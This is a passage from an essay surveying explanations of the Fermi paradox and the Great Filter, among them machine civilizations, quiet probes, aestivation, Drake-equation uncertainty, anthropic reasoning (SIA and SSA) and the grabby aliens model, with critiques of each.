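He supposes that a technology improves a millionfold between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete, which takes about twenty doublings. With one doubling a century, this detectable period lasts 2,000 years. With one every five years it lasts 100 years, and for self-improving machines that double their abilities every year it lasts 20. The galaxy could then hold many old civilizations whose radio signals we have missed.

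This too mainly addresses the lack of signals. Any structure that uses energy must release heat, whatever technology its builders have moved on to. Garrett accepts that Dyson swarms could last for millions of years and recommends looking for them. To explain why we see no such structures, and why no machines have taken over the solar system, he would need a reason for them not to expand.

The idea that most alien intelligence is artificial goes back further. Steven Dick, a historian of astronomy, argued in 2003 that we probably live in a "postbiological universe". He reasoned that if civilizations last long, most should be far older than ours, and cultural change will have overtaken biological evolution in them long ago. His "Intelligence Principle" holds that the main force in cultural evolution is the effort to preserve and improve knowledge and intelligence, so a culture that can increase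 its intelligence will do so. Because biological brains have limits, such a culture eventually builds machines that surpass them, or its members become machines themselves. Dick's argument depends on civilizations lasting, whereas Garrett's 2024 paper has nearly all of them collapse within two centuries.

In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, the astrophysicists Mario Livio and Martin Rees similarly describe biological intelligence as perhaps only a brief phase. They also suggest that machine intelligences need not be expansionist. Natural selection favoured animals that competed for food and territory, and machines that did not evolve in that way may lack the urge to expand.

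Only this second suggestion helps explain the silence. If most alien minds are artificial, the silence is more puzzling, because machines can survive long journeys far more easily than animals can. A quiet sky also requires that almost none of these machines expand, not just that they have no need to. Bailey responds to the idea that the desire to expand is a leftover of evolution by appealing to instrumental convergence. An AI does not need an instinct for conquest to expand if more resources would help it achieve its goal.

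In a May 2026 article, Sergey Popov gives a reason machines might not settle the galaxy. As Ivliev (2026) describes it in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, civilizations become so complex that they hand more and more strategic decisions to AI. If they had wanted to settle the galaxy mainly for prestige or romance, a rational AI will drop the plan. This hypothesis requires no deaths and no misaligned AI. But Popov has to assume that there are no good practical reasons to expand, or that almost no AI acts on them. Ivliev objects that rationality depends on goals. An AI without the goal of building an empire might still set up a backup in another star system in case of disaster at home.

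*Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) proposes that intelligent species die out because they have too few children. The average number of births per woman worldwide fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023. Dougan expects it to settle at about 1.35, well below the 2.1 needed to keep a population steady, which would leave about 10,000 people by 3000. He thinks other intelligent species would follow the same path once they had contraception and a comfortable life. As their numbers fell, machines would take over more of the work, but only as tools, and the machines would stop when the last of their makers died.

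Dougan argues that the machines would not carry on because machines never become conscious, and his evidence is that we do not see them colonizing the galaxy. This is circular, because he infers the claim about consciousness from the silence and then uses it to explain the silence. Expansion also does not require consciousness. A self-replicating probe needs only a working program, and a species facing centuries of decline could launch one as a tool. The population argument, like other claims about what all civilizations do, is vulnerable to exceptions. If some minority kept having large families generation after generation, it would eventually become the majority.

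Ivliev thinks that expansion continues, but quietly. His key threshold is "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry", industry beyond the home planet that AI can run, repair and extend with little biological help. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from it. Beyond that point, expansion takes few resources. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has 4.5 × 10^13 joules of kinetic energy, about what a square kilometre of perfect solar collectors near the Earth would gather in nine hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would supply a probe for each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years. At the same speed, probes could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years.

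Ivliev argues that backups are worthwhile if *pV* > *c*. Here *p* is the chance of a disaster that would destroy a civilization confined to one place, *V* is the value it puts on its own survival and knowledge, and *c* is the cost of the backups. Since *c* is tiny, even a modest concern for survival is enough to justify them. An AI with a small, finite goal might have a *V* of almost zero and stay at home. But Ivliev's argument does not require every civilization to want backups, because a single old one could spread them across a large region.

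He expects the probes to be small, dormant most of the time and careful around living planets, so searches for waste heat would not find them. He still thinks any old civilization within reach of us that passed the threshold should have left artefacts in the solar system or around nearby stars. He concludes from their apparent absence that there was probably no such civilization, and that the filter comes before autonomous space industry.

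The two halves of this argument are in tension, because the quieter the probes are, the less we learn from not having found one. Hardly anyone has looked for artefacts on the Moon or the asteroids, either. Ivliev's objection to Popov also applies to his own prediction, since a few civilizations that preferred to expand visibly would be enough to fill the sky. But this strengthens his conclusion about the filter, because if many civilizations had passed the threshold, some should have expanded in a way we could see, even if most sent only quiet probes. An AI could still be the filter if it ruined its makers before it could run an industry in space, which brings the argument back to war and early breakdown.

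### Machines that wait for a colder universe

A civilization could also have spread widely and be dormant now. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer. They assume that almost any goal benefits from more computation, and computation should take less energy when the universe is colder.

The reason is Landauer's limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information. At temperature *T*, this is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. A computer can avoid much of this heat by working in reversible steps, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors and clear memory. The coldest place to send the heat will eventually be the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, which cools as space expands. Its temperature cannot fall for ever, because accelerating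 expansion gives the universe a very low minimum temperature.

| Time from now | Background temperature | Minimum energy to erase one bit | Erasures per joule, relative to today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2.7 K | 2.6 × 10^−23 J | 1 |
| 270 billion years | 10^−8 K | 10^−31 J | 270 million |
| 1.4 trillion years | 2.7 × 10^−30 K | 2.6 × 10^−53 J | 10^30 |

A civilization that saved its energy until the far future could therefore do up to 10^30 times as much computation with it. Minds that run as software could switch themselves off in the meantime and experience no delay.

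The hypothesis requires some civilizations to have matured long before ours, taken over large regions and coordinated well enough to wait. They must also be able to defend their territory while remaining almost invisible. Sandberg and colleagues do not need every civilization to wait, because a dormant one that defended its territory could stop others from expanding there. They therefore have a better answer to the problem of exceptions than Popov or Dougan does.

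To do so, it would have to leave something awake, because otherwise rivals could take its resources and new civilizations could grow up inside its borders. Sandberg and colleagues note that the simplest precaution would be to prevent new civilizations from arising, but our existence shows that nobody has done that here. The owners would instead have to limit a young civilization's technology or eventually bring it into their own society. In the first case, humanity would face a late filter imposed by an older civilization, not by our own AI.

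A civilization saving its resources should also try to prevent waste. Sandberg and colleagues predict that we should see it strongly suppressing natural processes that reduce how much it could compute in the far future. Ordinary starlight seems to be such a process, since the Sun alone radiates away about four million tonnes of mass every second. Fusion converts less than 1% of a star's hydrogen into energy, so a civilization that knew how to use the rest might tolerate the loss. Still, ignoring the loss would be odd for a civilization willing to wait a trillion years to compute more efficiently.

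Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, dispute the reason for waiting. They argue that, at any temperature, erasing one bit of memory uses up one bit of negentropy, the amount by which a system falls short of its maximum disorder. The argument for waiting assumes that a computer must pass its disorder to the background radiation, but today's universe has many other places to put it.

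Suppose a civilization has one hot object and one cold one. Heat flowing between them can drive an engine, which powers a device that moves disorder out of the computer's memory and into the cold object. This can continue until the two objects reach the same temperature. In the ideal case, the number of bits erased is

(*S*_max − *S*)/(*k* ln 2)

where *S* is the entropy of the two objects at the start and *S*_max is their entropy once their temperatures are equal. The temperature of the sky does not appear in the formula, so the civilization gains nothing by waiting.

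Bennett and colleagues argue that waiting becomes worthwhile only after a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every temperature difference within it. Until then, the cooling of the universe gives the civilization another reason to expand. Even cold, inert matter is useful because it can form insulated containers that trap some of the background radiation and turn it into another cold object for a heat engine. Sandberg confirmed that they summarized his team's argument fairly. Bennett's team acknowledges that its model assumes the background radiation can absorb unlimited heat, and that a limit might undermine both sides' conclusions.

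Their rebuttal removes the main motive for aestivation, but an active civilization might still not give off detectable heat. The most efficient computers would avoid radiating heat into space, because they would lose a later opportunity to use the cold, so infrared surveys might miss them. But a civilization that economical would also have to stop its stars from shining freely into space, and the Sun shows no sign of such interference.

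## What probability and our own existence say about where the filter lies

We can only guess how machine civilizations would behave, so several researchers have tried to locate the filter by probability, using little more than the empty sky and our own existence. Their answers conflict. One calculation favors an early filter, another puts the filter ahead of us, and a third estimates that expanding civilizations already control almost half of the universe. The disagreement comes mostly from whether they treat our existence as no evidence, as evidence that observers are common, or as a clue to when civilizations appear.

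### Multiplying best guesses

People who use the Drake equation usually multiply single best guesses for each factor. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows that this hides the chance that one or more factors are tiny.

Suppose nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star produces a civilization, and all we know about each is that it lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each, the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then hold about 100 civilizations. The chance that it holds none is *e*^−100, or about 4 × 10^−44, so an empty galaxy would be very hard to explain.

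If we now draw each factor at random from its range, multiply them, and repeat many times, the average is still 100 civilizations, but a minority of high draws accounts for most of it. In half of the draws the expected number is below nine, and in about a quarter it is below one. Sandberg and colleagues found that the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time, so the mystery came from treating the guesses as certain.

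They then did this with the real factors. When they drew each one at random from estimates that other scientists had published, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy was 30%, and the chance that we are alone in the observable universe was 10%. With their own judgment of the uncertainties, the figures rose to 52% and 38%. Taking account of the empty sky raises them further, by an amount that depends on which evidence is used:

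| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization found at 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilization in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The evidence lowers the estimate of the most uncertain factor the most. In the last row, the median estimate for the fraction of suitable planets that develop life falls by a factor of about 10^37, while the median estimate for a civilization's lifetime hardly changes. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the filter is probably early, and that the silence gives us very little reason to fear for our own future.

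This conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. One input is a bell curve, on a logarithmic scale, for the rate at which life begins. Its standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude, so a rate 10^15 times below the median is only 0.3 standard deviations away, and there is a 38% chance of a rate at least that low before any astronomy enters the calculation. The curve's width is based partly on an analogy with proteins, which would take far longer than the age of the universe to fold by random search. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has shaped them. Chemistry before life would have needed some other shortcut, and nobody knows whether one existed.

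The later factors have much narrower ranges. The fraction of intelligent species that become detectable ranges only from 1% to 100%, which rules out by assumption a filter that stops all but one in a million at that stage. Someone who thinks that nearly every civilization builds an AI it cannot survive would dispute that 1% minimum. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion would change if this factor were radically uncertain, or if the uncertainty about the past steps shrank below seven orders of magnitude. The more basic point, that an empty galaxy should not astonish us, is safer because the published estimates support it even without the enormous spread.

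### Counting observers

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is evidence that favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in your situation they predict. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates two people if it lands heads and one if it lands tails. If you are one of those people and know nothing else, heads is twice as likely as tails under SIA.

Katja Grace applied this rule to the Great Filter in March 2010. She imagined three planets and three stages of life, with humanity at the middle stage. In each of three possible worlds, exactly one planet reaches the last stage, but the filter stops the other two at a different point in each world. The table shows the number of planets with life at each stage, assuming each has the same number of observers.

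| Where the filter lies | First stage | Our stage | Last stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the first stage and ours | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Between our stage and the last | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

The three worlds start out equally likely. Weighting them by their total populations gives 3:5:7. We also know we are at the middle stage, as are one third of the observers in the first world, one fifth in the second and three sevenths in the third. Multiplying the weights by these shares gives 1:1:3, so the probability of a late filter rises from 33% to 60%. With a realistic number of planets, the 3 would be enormous and a late filter would be almost certain.

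Let *p*_d be the chance that a star develops a civilization like ours and *p*_e the chance that such a civilization then expands. The empty sky implies that the product is tiny. SIA weights each value of *p*_d in proportion to its size, which pushes *p*_e down. Suppose the product is one in ten billion and, before this weighting, each order of magnitude for *p*_d between 10^−10 and 1 is equally likely. Afterward, there is a 90% chance that *p*_d is above one in ten, and therefore that *p*_e is below one in a billion.

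A commenter on the post *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* gave a version with more possibilities, setting aside the idea that we live in a simulation. The starting probabilities are 20% that intelligence is common and visible, 5% that it is common but invisible, 5% that it is common but destroys itself, and 70% that it is rare. The empty sky rules out the first possibility, and dividing the others by the remaining 80% gives 6.25%, 6.25% and 87.5%. There are vastly more observers like us if intelligence is common, so applying SIA reduces the probability that it is rare to almost zero and raises the other two to about 50% each.

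An expanding AI would not be this late filter, because an AI that spread would have passed the whole filter. *SIA says AI is no big threat* points out that SIA therefore makes such an AI much less likely, whether or not it shares our goals. SIA makes any fate that keeps civilizations quiet more likely, from nuclear war to an AI that kills its makers but does not spread.

Many philosophers reject SIA. The best-known objection involves two equally plausible theories of physics, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers. Under SIA, that theory is a trillion times more likely than the other, even without any experimental evidence. Supporters often adopt SIA because it cancels the Doomsday Argument, which infers from our place in the order of human births that there will not be many more people. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* finds the arguments for SIA flawed or, at best, inconclusive.

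The main alternative is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if chance had picked you from all the observers who actually exist in some reference class, the group you count yourself among. You then weight each world by the share of its observers who are at our stage, rather than by their number. In Grace's three worlds the shares are 1/3, 1/5 and 3/7, which raises the probability of a late filter only from 33% to 45%. If the last stage held far more people than the others, as a civilization spread over many galaxies might, the shares would approach a ratio of 1:1:3, the same result as under SIA. The result also depends on the reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose it. If the class contained only people at our stage, the share would be 100% in every world and we would learn nothing about where the filter lies.

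*The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016), by the astronomer Brian Lacki, describes a related "Universal Doomsday Argument". Interstellar societies would be so large that almost every observer would live in one, unless such societies were extremely rare. We don't live in one, so they are probably extremely rare. The argument doesn't show whether this is because life is rare or because most civilizations fail later.

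Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with Carl Shulman, accepts SIA for the sake of argument but reaches a different conclusion from Grace. Her argument assumes that people with experiences like ours exist only before a civilization expands. But an expanding civilization could run computer simulations containing huge numbers of such people. If it simulated a trillion times as many as would live in a universe of short-lived civilizations, SIA would favour the world with expansion by a trillion to one. We should then conclude that we are probably simulated, and SIA would give no strong reason to expect a late filter outside the simulation.

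Commenters on Xu's post replied that this does not improve our own prospects. Simulating an early civilization takes far less computing power than simulating one spread across the stars, so our simulation would probably end before we spread that far. If we assume that we are not simulated, Grace's conclusion follows again. That case may matter most in practice, since our choices would probably have larger consequences. Xu and Shulman do not endorse SIA. Given these replies, the argument for a late filter depends too heavily on this disputed rule to outweigh physical evidence about how hard the early steps were.

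### Why we are so early

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) argues that humanity appeared early in the universe's history. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, but 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last about 2,000 times as long. The chance of completing *n* hard steps grows as *t^n*, where *t* is the time available. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times more likely to complete them. Most civilizations should therefore arise in the distant future around small, long-lived stars. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

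Their explanation is a deadline. A grabby civilization expands fast, changes the look of the space it holds and prevents new civilizations from arising there. If such civilizations will soon fill the universe, anyone who finds themselves under an empty sky must have arisen early. The model has three parameters:

- The power *n* comes from the number of hard steps in the history of life on Earth. The team takes six as its middle estimate and considers 3 to 12 plausible.
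- The birth rate of grabby civilizations comes from today's date. The team assumes that our date is typical of when such civilizations begin, even if we never become one.
- The speed of expansion comes from the empty sky. Slow expanders would cover areas of the sky much larger than the full Moon. Fast ones arrive soon after their light, so few observers ever see them coming. This points to more than half the speed of light.

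Simulations with these values suggest that grabby civilizations now hold 40 to 50% of the universe. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand, they should meet another grabby civilization in 200 million to 2 billion years. Durham University's *Scientists' model suggests alien encounters are on the horizon* (2021) gives the figure as roughly a billion years.

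Quiet civilizations, which do not expand, could be more common. Let *R* be the number of civilizations for each one that becomes grabby, so that 1/*R* is the chance of getting through whatever filter remains. With six hard steps, *R* must exceed 10,000 for us to expect that even one other civilization has ever existed in our galaxy. For us to expect one to be active there now, *R* must exceed ten million, even if quiet civilizations last a million years. If humanity has a 1% chance of expanding, *R* is 100, and we should expect at most a few in a hundred galaxies like ours to have ever held another civilization. A higher chance that we will expand therefore implies a lower chance of finding neighbours. The model does not determine *R*, although Hanson and colleagues note that SIA favours higher values.

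The model applies whether or not the expanders are aligned with their makers. Hanson and colleagues argue that repeated selection for expansion makes individual motives mostly irrelevant, and an AI that destroyed its makers could itself become a grabby civilization. The chance 1/*R* therefore includes both aligned and misaligned expanders, so a high value is not necessarily good news for us.

### Disputes over the grabby model

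Tristan Cook rebuilt the model in 2022 and ran it under different rules for reasoning about our existence. With his middle set of starting assumptions, SIA gave less than a 0.1% chance that ours is the only civilization in the observable universe. SSA, with a reference class of observers in civilizations that had not yet expanded, gave 89%. Under SSA, short-lived habitable planets explained our early arrival better than a deadline did. The result reversed if Cook assumed that planets of long-lived stars can certainly support advanced life, because our early arrival then needed another explanation.

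Cook also thinks the original reasoning contains a mistake. Hanson's team estimates the number of hard steps by comparing Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long, but argues that we are early by comparing ourselves with civilizations on all planets. We are not especially early compared with civilizations on planets that stay habitable for about as long as Earth. In the wider group, many hard steps and long-lived planets would make a civilization like ours very unusual, which counts against that combination. Cook grants that other evidence, such as the apparent difficulty of particular steps, might still support a high number of hard steps.

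In the simulated world that best fitted the data, about 2.5% of civilizations like ours went on to expand. That would be a small late filter, accounting for less than two of the powers of ten that Hanson set out to explain. But Cook's inputs restricted the share to 1% or more, so his result cannot rule out a much larger late filter.

Much therefore depends on red dwarfs, the small stars that make up about three quarters of all stars. In *Solar Hegemony* (2025), the astronomer David Kipping tests several explanations for why we live early in the universe's history and orbit a Sun-like star. The data favour the idea that small stars produce no observers over pure luck by a factor of about 1,600. Kipping also tests a single date after which no new observers can arise anywhere, as a simple stand-in for grabby civilizations. This does about 70 times worse than the small-star explanation because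 a cutoff date would explain why we live early but not why we orbit a Sun-like star.

That is evidence against the deadline, though it rests on two data points and assumes we are typical observers. Kipping also leaves out the *t^n* rule, which creates most of the puzzle the deadline is meant to solve. Hanson and colleagues had already objected that the usual reasons for dismissing red dwarfs, such as flares and lost atmospheres, assume that advanced life must follow a path like Earth's. Many of these problems might matter little on an ocean-covered planet.

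The hard steps are also in dispute, since Mills and colleagues think the late transitions may have come late because the right conditions did. If few steps were hard, our early arrival is less surprising, and there is less need for a deadline to explain it. Ivliev's quiet probes would also violate the assumption that expanders are easy to see. Hanson and colleagues allow for expanders that make only subtle changes. In that case, the empty sky no longer sets a minimum expansion speed, and astronomers might look for faint circular borders.

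Kipping (2026) does without the hard steps in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*. In his model, each galaxy has a constant small chance of starting an expansion, which then spreads at a fixed speed and prevents new observers from arising wherever it reaches. If expansions could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and move at a tenth of the speed of light, half of the universe would be full by now even if only one galaxy in a million had ever started one. At close to the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough.

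Under SSA, we can infer little from our presence in an empty region about how full the rest is, since observers can arise only where there is still room. SIA, by contrast, favors whatever rate of expansion would put the most observers in our situation. If *λ* is the rate at which expansions start, the fraction of space still empty is *e*^(−*kλ*), where *k* depends on their speed and starting date. Kipping assumes that civilizations like ours arise in proportion to *λ*, so the number of observers in our situation is proportional to *λe*^(−*kλ*). This number is highest when *kλ* = 1, at which point about 63% of the universe is already full.

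This seems to contradict Grace, who used the same rule to argue that expansion is improbable. Their conclusions differ because Kipping fixes the chance that a civilization like ours expands, while Grace lets it vary. If it can vary, SIA favours a universe with many civilizations that almost never expand, and the 63% no longer follows.
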